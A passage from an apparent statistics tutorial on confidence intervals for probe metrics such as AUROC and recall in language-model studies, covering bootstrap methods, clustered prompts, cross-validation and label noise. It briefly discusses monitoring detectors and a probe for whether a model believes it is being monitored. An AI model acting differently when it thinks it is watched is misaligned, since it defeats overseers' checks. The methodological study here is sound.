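The interval for d looks much wider than the one for an AUROC, mostly because the two measures use different scales. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, a d of 0.5 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.64, and the interval from 0.1 to 0.9 corresponds to AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.74. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives almost the same range for an AUROC of 0.64 with 50 examples per class. The conversion is less reliable for SAE latents, because a latent that is zero on most inputs and large on a few is far from normally distributed. A few strong activations can change the mean and standard deviation, and therefore d, while the AUROC depends only on how the activations are ranked.

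## Simulation studies of confidence intervals in small samples

An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate assumes that AUROCs from repeated samples follow a bell curve around the true value. This assumption fails when the true AUROC is close to 1 and there are few examples, because a sample's AUROC can then be far below the true value but only slightly above it, which gives the distribution a long lower tail. Several other intervals are designed to handle this skew. Simulation can show which of them work at the sample sizes of a probing study, because the person running it knows the true AUROC.

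### The bootstrap for AUROC

The bootstrap treats the sample as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from it. For an AUROC, the steps are:

1. Take the test scores of the n1 positive and n0 negative examples.
2. Draw n1 scores from the positives with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Draw n0 scores from the negatives in the same way.
3. Compute the AUROC of the redrawn scores.
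4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, typically 10,000.
5. Sort the results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

Stratified resampling draws examples separately within each class, which keeps the class sizes fixed. Like the formulas above, it accounts for only the uncertainty from the test examples.

In the six-name example from earlier, the known names scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the unknown names scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. One redraw might contain 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 for the known names and 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 for the unknown ones. Five of the nine pairs are then in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.56. The only misranked pair in the original data is 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 1.0 in any redraw that lacks at least one of these scores, which is just over half of all redraws. The interval calculated from every possible redraw is 0.56 to 1.00, while DeLong's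 standard error gave 0.58 to 1.20.

This is the percentile interval. The "basic" bootstrap reflects it around the estimate, so if the redraws reach 0.33 below the estimate, the interval extends 0.33 above it. For the six names, that gives 0.78 to 1.22, which is longer on the wrong side. The bias-corrected and accelerated interval, or BCa, uses the same redraws but takes different percentiles. It corrects the percentiles based on the share of redraws that fall below the original estimate and on how unevenly single examples affect the result. The researcher measures this unevenness by leaving out each example in turn.

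### Intervals from a formula

To compute a logit-transformed interval, the researcher first converts the AUROC A to its logit, ln(A/(1 − A)), which stretches the region near 1. The standard error on this scale is SE/(A(1 − A)), where SE is the ordinary standard error of A. The researcher adds and subtracts 1.96 times this standard error from the logit, then converts the two endpoints back to AUROCs. The resulting interval always lies between 0 and 1 and, when A is high, extends further below A than above it.

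Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, proposed a formula simple enough for a pocket calculator:

A ± 1.96 × √(A(1 − A) / (0.75n − 1))

Here n is the number of examples in both classes combined. The formula replaces the estimated variance with the largest variance possible when the classes are equal in size and a higher score always means a higher chance of being positive. A version with a continuity correction adds 1/(2n) on each side. Since the formula uses only the AUROC and the sample size, a reader can apply it to a paper that reports nothing else.

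### How a simulation measures coverage

To measure coverage, a researcher sets up a population with a known AUROC, draws a sample from it, computes the interval, and checks whether it contains the true value. The researcher repeats this thousands of times, and the share of intervals that contain the true value estimates the coverage. At a coverage of 95%, the standard error of this estimate is 0.2 percentage points with 10,000 samples and 0.7 points with 1,000.

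The answer also depends on the population sampled. Kottas and colleagues drew scores from two bell curves, a common choice that may not resemble the scores of a real probe. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, instead started from the outputs of 19 trained models on each of 12 image classification tasks. None of the several standard distributions they tested fitted these outputs, so they smoothed the outputs into a continuous distribution for each model and task, treated it as the true distribution, and drew their samples from it.

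### Coverage for AUROC

Kottas and colleagues simulated true AUROCs of about 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 with 20, 50 and 100 examples per class. The ordinary untransformed interval reached 95% coverage only in the easiest case, an AUROC of 0.7 with 100 per class. At 0.9 with 20 per class, its coverage was 89%, so it missed the true value about twice as often as it should. The table also works out each interval for a measured AUROC of 0.95 with 20 per class, using the Hanley-McNeil standard error of 0.036 for the first two rows:

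| Interval | Measured AUROC of 0.95, 20 per class | Simulated coverage, 20 per class |
|---|---|---|
| Untransformed | 0.88 to 1.02 | 89% at a true AUROC of 0.9 |
| Logit-transformed | 0.81 to 0.99 | up to 96% |
| Modified Wald | 0.87 to 1.03 | 93% to 94% |
| Modified Wald, continuity-corrected | 0.86 to 1.04 | close to the logit interval |

With 50 or 100 observations per class, the logit interval covered the true value about 95% of the time at every AUROC in the study. Kottas and colleagues cite a 2008 comparison of nine nonparametric intervals by Qin and Hotilovac, which also favoured the logit interval over the untransformed version. Its drawback is that it extends far below the estimated AUROC. In tests of whether an AUROC exceeds 0.80 with 20 observations per class, the continuity-corrected Wald interval had up to 17 percentage points more power.

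The modified Wald interval is too narrow when the classes differ in size, because its formula uses only the total number of examples. Its median coverage was 93% with one positive for every two negatives, and 76% with one for every nine. The logit interval's coverage was only slightly below 95% even at one to nine. In the earlier example of 50 positives and 1,000 negatives at an AUROC of 0.75, the modified Wald formula gives a half-width of 0.030, while the two formulas that take class sizes into account give 0.080 and 0.069.

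Kottas and colleagues also grouped the scores into five equally common categories to create ties. This hardly changed the median coverage, which is mildly reassuring for SAE latents, although a latent that is zero on most inputs has far more ties.

André and colleagues tested bootstrap intervals for AUROCs computed class by class and then averaged. For a typical model and task, the percentile interval reached coverage of at least 92.5% with about 25 examples in total. BCa did slightly better than the percentile method for AUROC, and the basic bootstrap was almost always the worst. They still recommend the percentile method as the most robust choice, because BCa can break down for statistics that often stay the same when one example is removed, such as the median. BCa's coverage for the median got worse as the samples grew.

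An interval can have good coverage and still be too wide to be useful. In a typical case, the AUROC interval was still more than 0.05 wide with 1,000 examples in total. Many of these tasks have several classes of unequal size. For 1,000 examples split equally between two classes and an AUROC of 0.90, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives a width of 0.04.

The choice of method matters little for a probe with 50 or more examples per class and an AUROC that is not close to 1. At an AUROC of 0.90 with 50 examples per class, the untransformed interval runs from 0.84 to 0.96 and the logit interval from 0.82 to 0.95. The difference between the two intervals is much smaller than the sampling error.

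### Coverage for accuracy, recall and precision

Accuracy is the share of examples that a classifier gets right. It is easier to study in small samples than the AUROC because each example is classified either correctly or incorrectly. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using the usual error bars of 1.96 standard errors, which are based on the central limit theorem, for language model tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. On a real tool-use test with 20 questions, they found that these error bars sometimes extended past 100% and sometimes had zero width.

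The simulation drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each one, it generated 200 tests at each of four lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 tests in all. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The percentile bootstrap also fell short of its stated level in small samples. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals both did well. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy under which the observed number of correct answers would not be surprising. The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that every accuracy is equally likely, which gave it an advantage because the simulation drew its accuracies that way.

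The 92.5% coverage is an average over all accuracies, and coverage is lower at some of them. For a true accuracy of 0.95 and 100 questions, an exact calculation gives about 88%. Probes that separate known from unknown names often have accuracies close to 0.95. If a probe classifies 48 of 50 names correctly, the usual interval is 0.91 to 1.01 and the Wilson interval is 0.87 to 0.99.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, concentrated on high-performing classifiers and small labelled sets. The measures were recall, the share of true positives that the classifier finds, and precision, the share of its positive calls that are correct. At a true value of 0.95, the coverage of the two most common methods was:

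| Relevant examples | Usual interval | Percentile bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.1% | 38.1% |
| 20 | 66% | 66% |

Nearly all of these misses occur because the sampled positives contain no errors. Both methods then give an interval from 1.0 to 1.0, which does not contain the true recall of 0.95. At that recall, this happens in 60% of samples with 10 positives and 36% of samples with 20.

Anglin corrects the bootstrap by adding one invented success and one invented failure to the sample before resampling. Some resamples then contain a failure even if the real data had none. This brought coverage to 95% or above for the proportions and sample sizes in the study. BCa helped less. Its coverage was still too low with fewer than 50 examples at a true value of 0.90 and with fewer than 75 at 0.95. For ordinary proportions, Anglin prefers the Agresti-Coull interval, which adds two successes and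 two failures and then applies the usual formula.

The sample size that matters for a metric is often smaller than the dataset. Recall depends only on the positives, and precision only on the examples that the classifier labels positive. Estimating a recall of 0.90 to within 0.05 by the Agresti-Coull method requires 145 positives, and a recall of 0.80 requires 245. In Anglin's simulations of the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, one example in ten was positive, so datasets of 30 to 100 examples had about 3 to 10 positives. At these sizes, the percentile bootstrap rarely reached even 90% coverage.

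These results do not apply directly to the AUROC. A proportion from 20 examples can take only 21 values, whereas an AUROC from 20 examples per class can take several hundred and equals exactly 1.0 much less often. This is probably why the bootstrap does much better for AUROC than for recall at similar sample sizes, though the advantage disappears when the classes are perfectly separated.

### Perfect separation

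If every positive example in the sample scores higher than every negative one, the same is true in every bootstrap resample, however many are drawn. All 10,000 AUROCs are therefore 1.0, and the percentile interval runs from 1.0 to 1.0. The BCa interval is undefined because leaving out an example never changes the AUROC, and a logit-transformed interval cannot be computed because the logit of 1 is infinite. DeLong's standard error is zero. André and colleagues call such zero-width intervals misleading because they hide the uncertainty about cases missing from the sample.

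The sample does limit how common those cases can be. If a probe misclassifies a share q of the population, the chance of seeing no errors in 50 examples is (1 − q)^50. This falls to 5% when q is 5.8%, so an error rate near 6% is compatible with a perfect result. A common shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide 3 by the number of examples. A two-sided 95% interval puts 2.5% in each tail, so its upper limit is slightly higher, at 7.1%, the figure given earlier for a latent that fired on none of 50 real entities.

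The same reasoning gives a rough limit for the AUROC. Suppose 5.8% of known names belong to an unusual group, perhaps names with rare spellings, that the probe scores below all the unknown ones. The true AUROC is then 0.94, and a sample of 50 known names will miss the whole group one time in twenty. If the scores in both classes instead follow bell curves of equal width, perfect separation with 50 names per class would be very unlikely at a true AUROC of 0.94. But the data can't rule out the unusual group, because we are assuming that the sample contains none of its members.

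Kottas and colleagues list three kinds of interval that still give a result at an AUROC of 1. The first, which Bamber proposed in 1975, uses a variance estimated from the scores. This variance is zero when the AUROC is 1, so the interval again has no width. The second is the Wilson interval, with the total number of examples as the sample size. For 50 examples per class, its lower end is 0.963, or 0.954 with a continuity correction. The third is their own continuity-corrected Wald interval. Only the correction is left in this case, so the lower end is 0.995, which is hardly better than zero width. The Wilson interval is the most sensible of the three, but the simulation did not include true AUROCs above 0.91, so its coverage near 1 is unknown.

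A researcher with a perfect score can report the counts and an upper limit on the error rate, such as "0 errors on 50 known and 50 unknown names, so up to 7% of either class could be misclassified". This limit requires a cut-off chosen before looking at the test scores, because one placed afterwards in the gap between the two classes' scores will fit these examples better than new ones. With 50 examples, Anglin's bootstrap gives an interval from 0.94 to 1.00 for the share classified correctly, but Anglin did not test it for AUROC. The gap between the lowest positive and the highest negative score is also worth reporting, because a wide gap makes errors on similar names less likely, though it is little evidence about unusual ones.

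Galeone and colleagues' probe made no errors on 100 held-out questions. By the same calculation, its error rate on similar questions could be as high as 3%, or 3.6% with a two-sided interval. Two layers or models that both score 1.0 on such a set may differ by a few percentage points in true accuracy, and only more or harder examples can show which is better.

Near-perfect scores have a milder version of this problem. If one of 50 positives scores below ten of the 50 negatives, and the other positives score above every negative, the AUROC is 0.996. About 36% of bootstrap resamples leave out that one positive and give an AUROC of 1.0. The lower end of the interval depends mostly on how many times it is drawn in the remaining resamples.

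### Recall at a low false-positive rate

A detector that monitors mostly harmless inputs is useful only if it rarely raises a false alarm, so many papers report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 5%. Researchers set the cut-off so that 5% of the negatives score above it, then calculate the share of positives above the same cut-off. Unlike the AUROC, which uses the position of every negative, this measure depends on the few highest-scoring negatives.

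*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a model's activations to try to detect whether a mathematics problem was part of its reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards correct answers. For each of three models, it compares 30 problems from the training data (members) with 30 from a 2026 competition (non-members). Five percent of 30 is 1.5, so no cut-off can let through exactly 5% of the non-members. The nearest possible rates are 3.3% (one non-member) and 6.7% (two).

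Suppose the rule allows a false-positive rate of at most 5% in the sample. The cut-off is then the second-highest non-member score, and recall is the share of members above it. The true false-positive rate at this cut-off averages 6.5%, and in 95% of samples it lies between 0.8% and 17%, whatever the shape of the score distribution. Recall "at 5%" may therefore correspond to very different true false-positive rates in different samples.

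This uncertainty adds to the ordinary uncertainty about the share of members above the cut-off. In a large sample, the variance of the recall R at false-positive rate f is approximately

Var = R(1 − R)/n1 + s² × f(1 − f)/n0

where s is the slope of the ROC curve at f, or how much recall changes when the false-positive rate changes slightly. The slope is usually steep at low rates. For two bell curves of equal width and an AUROC of 0.75, recall at 5% is 0.24 and the slope is about 3. With 30 examples per class, the half-width of the interval is 0.28, and the cut-off accounts for 70% of the variance. The half-width for the AUROC is 0.12. Measuring this recall to within 0.05 takes about 960 examples per class, compared with 182 for the AUROC.

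Gwak and colleagues computed percentile intervals for one of the models, Eurus, from 10,000 stratified redraws, setting a new cut-off each time. They compared their own score with Self-Critique, an existing method based on the model's outputs, and with a combination of the two. They repeated the test after one and two further rounds of training:

| Training stage | Score | Recall at 5% | 95% interval |
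|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | LaRA | 0.192 | 0.033 to 0.444 |
| Initial | Combined | 0.154 | 0.000 to 0.654 |
| After round 1 | Self-Critique | 0.233 | 0.054 to 0.417 |
| After round 1 | LaRA | 0.192 | 0.040 to 0.409 |
| After round 1 | Combined | 0.269 | 0.077 to 0.519 |
| After round 2 | Self-Critique | 0.367 | 0.179 to 0.645 |
| After round 2 | LaRA | 0.154 | 0.000 to 0.591 |
| After round 2 | Combined | 0.231 | 0.000 to 0.920 |

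The last interval excludes almost no possible values. A few non-members presumably have higher combined scores than most members. The highest-scoring non-member is missing from 36% of redraws and appears at least twice in 26%, so the cut-off varies a lot between redraws, and so does recall. These intervals may be too narrow or too wide, since none of the simulation studies above measured coverage for recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

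The AUROC intervals are narrower but still wide. Self-Critique had an AUROC of 0.679 after the first round, with an interval from 0.519 to 0.825. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives a similar interval, from 0.54 to 0.81.

Some of the recall values can't come from 30 members. A recall of 0.192 is 5 out of 26, and 0.154 is 4 out of 26, which suggests that four members had no LaRA score. The main results table and the table with the intervals also have different values for the same tests. Self-Critique's AUROC after the second round is 0.78 in the main table but 0.704 in the interval table. The combined score's recall is 0.38 in the main table but 0.231 in the interval table.

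Gwak and colleagues acknowledge that small differences in recall are not meaningful at this sample size, but maintain that their conclusions about AUROC hold. They mainly claim an AUROC up to 9.6% higher than that of the best earlier method and a recall 3.5 times as high. Both figures match the results for another model, LIMR, where the AUROC was 0.80 against 0.73 and the recall 0.46 against 0.13. They report no intervals for LIMR, citing limited computing resources, although a bootstrap of existing scores takes seconds. With 30 per class and a correlation of 0.5 between the two AUROCs, the difference of 0.07 has a standard error of 0.06, so it is not significant.

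### Intervals from 21,000 examples

At the other extreme, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, trained probes to predict when a language model would answer a medical question incorrectly. They used four models, with 20,717 to 21,169 questions per model. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.77 to 0.86, with bootstrap intervals 0.010 to 0.014 wide. For BioMistral, a medical model, the interval ran from 0.803 to 0.814. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives about the same width, 0.012, for the model's roughly 9,400 wrong and 11,600 correct answers.

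The LaRA interval for Self-Critique was about 26 times as wide as the interval from Vankadaru and colleagues. They had 350 times as many examples, which by itself narrows an interval by a factor of about 19. Most of the remaining difference comes from their higher AUROC.

Their intervals give precise estimates of performance on one particular mixture of questions, drawn from four datasets of very different difficulty. Another model, Meditron, incorrectly answered 74% of the questions in a medical licensing exam set but only 5% of those in a set of automatically generated questions about research abstracts. The overall AUROC for Meditron was 0.796, with an interval from 0.790 to 0.803. The class counts for each dataset imply that a score based only on which dataset a question came from would reach 0.77. When Vankadaru and colleagues trained and tested probes within each of the two largest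 datasets, which supply almost three quarters of the questions, the AUROCs were 0.61 and 0.58.

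## What counts as one example: repeated prompts, templates and folds

The intervals in the last two sections assume that every example is an independent draw from its class, which is not true of many probing datasets. For example, a researcher may ask the model for the birthplace, birth date, height and team of each of 100 basketball players, and record an activation for every question. The dataset then has 400 rows, but if a player's rare name causes the probe to err in one row, it will probably do the same in that player's other three. Repeating the study with new players would replace each player's four rows together.

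### The design effect

Survey statisticians call the resulting loss of precision the design effect. Suppose each entity contributes m prompts, and the results for two prompts about the same entity have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the overall average is then

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times as large as it would be with the same number of independent prompts. The second term comes from the covariances, since each prompt shares its entity with m − 1 others. With four prompts per entity and a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4. The 400 prompts therefore contain as much information as 400/3.4, or about 118, independent ones, and the standard error is √3.4 = 1.84 times what a calculation with 400 would give.

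This table shows the effective number of examples for 100 entities:

| Prompts per entity | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 167 | 133 | 111 |
| 4 | 250 | 160 | 118 |
| 10 | 357 | 182 | 122 |
| Unlimited | 500 | 200 | 125 |

At a correlation of 0.8, even an unlimited number of prompts adds no more information than 25 extra entities would. Repeated prompts help more when results vary a lot within an entity, because averaging then removes noise.

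A researcher can estimate ρ from the data as (B − W)/(B + (m − 1)W), where W is the average variance of the results within an entity and B is m times the variance of the entity averages. For an AUROC, the results to use are the placement values from DeLong's method. Suppose there are 50 known and 50 unknown entities with four prompts each, and the AUROC is 0.75. Treating the data as 200 independent examples per class gives a half-width of 0.048. If the placement values have a correlation of 0.8 within each entity, the half-width is 0.088.

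In some designs ρ is exactly 1. Models such as Gemma 2 process text from left to right, so the activation at the last token of a name depends only on the text up to that point. If four prompts differ only in the question after the name, they produce the same activation four times. The study then has 100 examples, regardless of how many rows are in the dataset.

### Redrawing and splitting by entity

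The cluster bootstrap handles repeated prompts without an explicit estimate of ρ. It works like the ordinary stratified bootstrap, except that it resamples whole entities instead of single examples. Each time it draws an entity, it adds all of that entity's prompts to the new sample, so an entity drawn twice has its prompts included twice.

The method also works when entities have different numbers of prompts. It keeps the question templates fixed, so if every entity appears in the same four templates, the interval applies only to new entities in those four wordings. Any claim about other wordings has a sample size of only four templates.

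The train/test split should follow the same grouping. A probe with thousands of weights can learn to recognise individual names. If three prompts about a player are in the training set and the fourth is in the test set, the probe can get the fourth right without having learned anything about familiarity in general. The test score will then be too high, and the cluster bootstrap can't correct it, because it only resamples the inflated scores.

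### When there are only a few sources

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much repetition costs in tests of language models. One experiment used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems that generates many variants from each template. Qiu had a small mathematics model answer the problems, then drew 1,000 samples of 100 problems from different numbers of templates. "Coverage" here is the share of 95% intervals that contained the model's accuracy on the whole pool:

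| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ignoring templates | Coverage, redrawing templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide in every row, while the true spread more than tripled. Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance between problems. With ρ at 0.74, the design effect for ten variants per template is 7.7, so 100 problems give about as much precision as 13 independent ones. Going from five to ten variants per template would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

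The last column shows that the cluster bootstrap also fails when there are few clusters. Redrawing k clusters multiplies the estimated variance of their average by (k − 1)/k, which makes it 2% too low with 50 clusters and a third too low with three. Qiu's ten templates came from three difficulty levels, which left three or four per level. The problem was worse in a second experiment with 40 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software repositories. Redrawing repositories gave 91% coverage with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one, because every redraw of a single repository is identical and the interval has no width.

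Qiu's solution is to estimate ρ from a separate pilot study and multiply the width of the ordinary interval by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). This brought coverage of the accuracy score to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated samples in both experiments. Qiu recommends a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources. With six source questions, the error in the predicted increase in spread ranged from −38% to +20% in most runs. The correction worked less well for a score that gives credit if any of 16 attempts is correct, with coverage as low as 76%.

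Pilot data can leak into the evaluation set even when the two use different templates. Qiu first separated pilot templates from evaluation templates within each difficulty level, then noticed that templates at different levels came from the same original questions. Between 28 and 37 of these questions were in both the pilot and evaluation sets. Separating by original question barely changed the accuracy results, but it lowered the estimated ρ for the 16-attempt score from 0.42 to 0.28. Qiu notes that the new pilot also had fewer questions, which may explain part of the drop. Entity datasets can have similar links, such as a film and a song with the same title.

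Researchers must also decide which grouping counts as a source. A large design effect does not settle this, because a grouping adds sampling error only if a repeat of the study would draw different groups. Qiu showed this with another mathematics benchmark, MATH-500. When each sample took its problems from 12 of the 35 combinations of subject and difficulty, the score varied almost three times as much as in the comparison design. When every sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels, ordinary intervals covered the true value 99% of the time.

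In the study by Ferrando and colleagues, the highest-level groups are players, movies, cities and songs. For a claim about these four types, the types are fixed and the entities are the sample, so it is appropriate to compute the interval by redrawing entities. But if the claim is about names in general, the four types are themselves a sample of all possible types, and Qiu's results suggest that redrawing only four clusters would give an interval that is much too narrow. Ferrando and colleagues required a latent to work on all four types, which is useful evidence but doesn't give a confidence interval for a fifth type.

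### What recent studies redraw

Published intervals differ widely in what they redraw, and papers often do not draw attention to the choice:

| Study | What the bootstrap redraws | What a narrow interval indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Prompts with all their responses, or single questions | Similar result on new prompts of the same kind |
| Kumar and colleagues | 50 random splits of the same data | Similar average with other splits of that data |
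| Delisle and Tan, main comparison | 75 Wikipedia articles | Similar result with other articles |
| Delisle and Tan, GPT-2 check | Training runs and 30 articles | Similar result with other training runs and articles |

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) examines how much a model's activations improve error detection when a detector already has the response text, token probabilities and other outside information. In one task, the model had to name the catalogue identifier of a hacking technique or software weakness, and the detector had to predict whether the model had made the identifier up. For the Qwen model, the data contained 8,664 responses to 1,508 prompts, with up to six responses per prompt. The researchers kept all responses to a prompt on the same side of each split and resampled them together. Grouping responses this way matters most for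 the smaller class, the wrong responses, because all 693 of them came from only 345 prompts.

Activations raised the AUROC by 0.0016 on this task (interval 0.0006 to 0.0028) and by 0.029 on 1,750 multiple-choice questions (interval 0.019 to 0.039). Before the analysis, the researchers had decided to count a gain as too imprecise if its interval was wider than 0.04. Both intervals were narrower than that. Only one of the six main Qwen analyses exceeded the limit. It was a comparison on the multiple-choice questions in which the detector was not given token probabilities and related signals, and its gain was 0.257 (interval 0.227 to 0.287).

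A fixed limit on interval width is easy to apply, but in these results it excludes a gain about 17 standard errors above zero and allows one whose interval is wider than the gain. The limit also applies to the difference between two AUROCs on the same examples, which is often easier to measure than either AUROC alone.

Li and colleagues grouped the data by prompt, so the same identifier could appear in both training and test data. This is a serious limitation because a detector using only the identifier's text reached an AUROC of 0.983, higher than the 0.944 of the activations alone. In a follow-up that turned each identifier into a separate statement, more than 93% of the test statements had an exact copy in the training data. The researchers had planned to repeat the analysis with no identifier in both sets if the links between prompts and identifiers left enough separate groups, but they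 concluded that the data could not support an estimate for unseen identifiers. Their intervals therefore apply to new prompts that use mostly the same identifiers.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) compared 27 ways to predict whether an AI agent will click in the wrong place on a screen. They randomly split each dataset into 20% for calibration and 80% for testing, and repeated the split with 50 seeds. The main text describes a stratified bootstrap, but the intervals in the appendix come from resampling the results from the 50 seeds. For the best method on each combination of open model and dataset, these intervals are only 0.004 to 0.013 wide.

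All 50 test sets come from the same screenshots, and any two share most of them. Running more seeds can make the interval as narrow as desired without adding any new screenshots. For a method that needs no training, the AUROC changes between seeds only because each split leaves out a different fifth of the data. The standard deviation between seeds is then about half the standard error from sampling the screenshots, and averaging over 50 seeds divides it by about seven. The resulting interval is about 14 times too narrow for a claim about new screenshots.

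The larger Qwen model clicked correctly on 92.7% of ScreenSpot-V2. The best error detector had an AUROC of 0.764, with a reported interval from 0.757 to 0.770. A sample of 1,000 such screenshots would contain about 73 errors. An interval over those screenshots would be about 0.12 wide by the formulas for unequal classes, compared with the reported width of 0.013.

The same problem affects p-values. On another dataset, Kumar and colleagues compared two methods that use the model's activations and found a difference in AUROC of 0.007, with a p-value of 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. That p-value is the smallest their test can produce with 50 pairs, which means one method scored higher on every split. The splits share data, so these 50 results are far from independent. They show that the ranking on these screenshots does not depend on the split, but a new set of screenshots could reverse it.

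In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained several SAEs on the same activations from different random starts. They ranked the latents by how much the language model's predictions worsened without each one, and checked how many of the top 50 had a close match in another SAE. For GPT-2, only 5.5% had one on average. Resampling the 75 articles used for the ranking gave an interval from 5.5% to 5.5%.

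That interval has no width because the choice of articles hardly mattered, but it does not account for variation between training runs. In a separate check with ten runs, Delisle and Tan redrew both runs and articles, and the interval was 5.0% to 8.1%. For a modified SAE in the same check, the match rate was 65.4%, with an interval from 58.8% to 69.1%. Neither analysis redraws the latents, because the top 50 are the complete set that the ranking selects, not a random sample.

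### Cross-validation

Small studies often use cross-validation instead of a separate test set. The researcher divides the examples into K folds, trains a probe on all but one, tests it on the fold left out, and repeats this until every example has been tested once. Many papers then report the standard deviation of the fold scores divided by √K as the standard error. This calculation is valid only if the fold scores are independent, but the folds' training sets overlap. Any two training sets share 75% of their examples with five folds and 89% with ten.

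*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) identifies two ways in which errors on different examples become correlated. The two probes may have learned from the same training examples, and one test example may belong to the training set of the probe that classifies the other. Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet worked out the consequences in 2004. As *Estimating the standard error of cross-Validation-Based estimators of classifier performance* (2019) explains, their analysis needs only three quantities: the variance σ² of the error on one example, the covariance ω between errors in the same fold, and the covariance γ between errors in different folds. With n examples and b per fold, the variance of the cross-validated error rate is

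Var = σ²/n + ω(b − 1)/n + γ(n − b)/n

The estimate from the spread of the folds is too low by γ on average. Even a small correlation matters because it applies to so many pairs. With 100 entities, an error rate of 25%, and a correlation of 0.005 between any two errors, the true standard error is 5.3 percentage points, but the spread of the folds gives about 4.3. More data does not necessarily make the underestimate smaller relative to the variance, since Bengio and Grandvalet's simulations suggest that γ and the variance both shrink in proportion to 1/n.

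Bengio and Grandvalet also proved that no formula gives an unbiased estimate of this variance from a single run of cross-validation for every data distribution. The average product of two errors from different folds estimates γ plus the square of the true error rate, and the two can't be separated using a single run. As in Qiu's test with one repository, the whole dataset behaves like one large cluster, so it contains no information about how much clusters differ.

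Biased variance estimates can still be useful. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) lists several estimates that allow for the correlation between errors, and warns that ignoring it can greatly understate the variance. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) avoids the impossibility result by using at least two independent repetitions of the whole procedure. In a probing study with one set of entities, however, reshuffling the folds does not produce independent repetitions, because every repetition uses the same entities. The spread between repetitions therefore has the same limitation as the spread between the 50 seeds.

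The spread across five folds is also a poor estimate because five values are too few. Even if the folds were independent, a standard deviation calculated from five values could easily be anywhere between a third and five thirds of the true one. The interval for a fixed test set of n entities is a better starting point. For 100 entities and 75% accuracy, its half-width is 8.5 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger if γ is positive.

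### Why some probes score below chance

A probe that has learned nothing should be right half the time on balanced classes. Some probes do much worse, which is odd because reversing their predictions would make them useful. One cause is that splitting a finite, balanced dataset makes the training and test sets depend on each other.

Leave-one-out testing can push a classifier's accuracy below chance when the classes are equal in size. With 50 known and 50 unknown names, holding out a known name leaves 49 known and 50 unknown names for training. A classifier that ignores the activations and predicts the more common class will answer "unknown", which is wrong. It makes the opposite mistake when the held-out name is unknown, so its accuracy is 0%. Galeone and colleagues tested their probe this way on equal classes, but the bias lowers scores, so it can't explain their perfect result.

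The same thing can happen within a topic. A researcher who trained linear probes on 80% of about 3,000 true and false statements about cities found that some probes scored below 50% on the rest. Suppose the dataset has ten statements about India, five of them true. If both of the India statements in the test set are false, the training set has five true ones and only three false ones. A probe that learns to associate India with truth will get both test statements wrong. Averaged over all ways of choosing two test statements, such a probe is right 28% of the time. The effect fades as the topic grows:

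| Statements on the topic, half true | Expected accuracy with 20% held out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 28% |
| 100 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 47% |

The smallest case of this problem is a dataset that includes each statement and its negation. If the statement is in the training set and its negation is in the test set, a probe that has memorised the city will answer wrongly. Keeping each pair on one side of the split solves this, and equal class proportions in every fold prevent the leave-one-out problem. Drawing both sets with replacement from the full dataset also removes the dependence, but some statements will then appear in both. A rerun of the city experiment on 10,000 generated inputs apparently did not produce the very low scores.

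Shuffling the labels and repeating the entire procedure shows what score to expect when there is no signal. If the shuffled score averages 0.42, a real score of 0.50 may reflect some signal, even though comparing it with 0.5 would suggest none. The shuffling must keep related examples together as the real labels do, or the shuffled scores will not include the effect of that grouping.

### Errors that more examples do not reduce

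A correct choice of resampling unit makes an interval valid for new samples from the same source, labelled in the same way. Labelling errors shift the value at its centre. If a random share e of the examples in each labelled class belongs to the other class, a true AUROC of A becomes

0.5 + (1 − 2e)(A − 0.5)

With 10% of labels wrong, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.95 will score 0.86 on average. Testing more entities narrows the interval around 0.86 until it excludes 0.95. Errors that depend on the input can instead raise the AUROC. For example, an answer checker that rejects unusual spellings may label foreign names as unknown, and a probe that detects foreign names will then score well at detecting unfamiliar ones.

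The classes may also differ in ways unrelated to the property of interest. One probe, built to detect whether a model believed it was being monitored, had an AUROC of 1.00. Removing a single tag from the prompt lowered the AUROC to 0.50, while removing a random piece of text of the same length made little difference. Every new sample from the same prompts would have contained the tag, so a larger test set would still have given a perfect score. Finding such a cue requires changing the prompt or using examples in which the cue does not predict the label.

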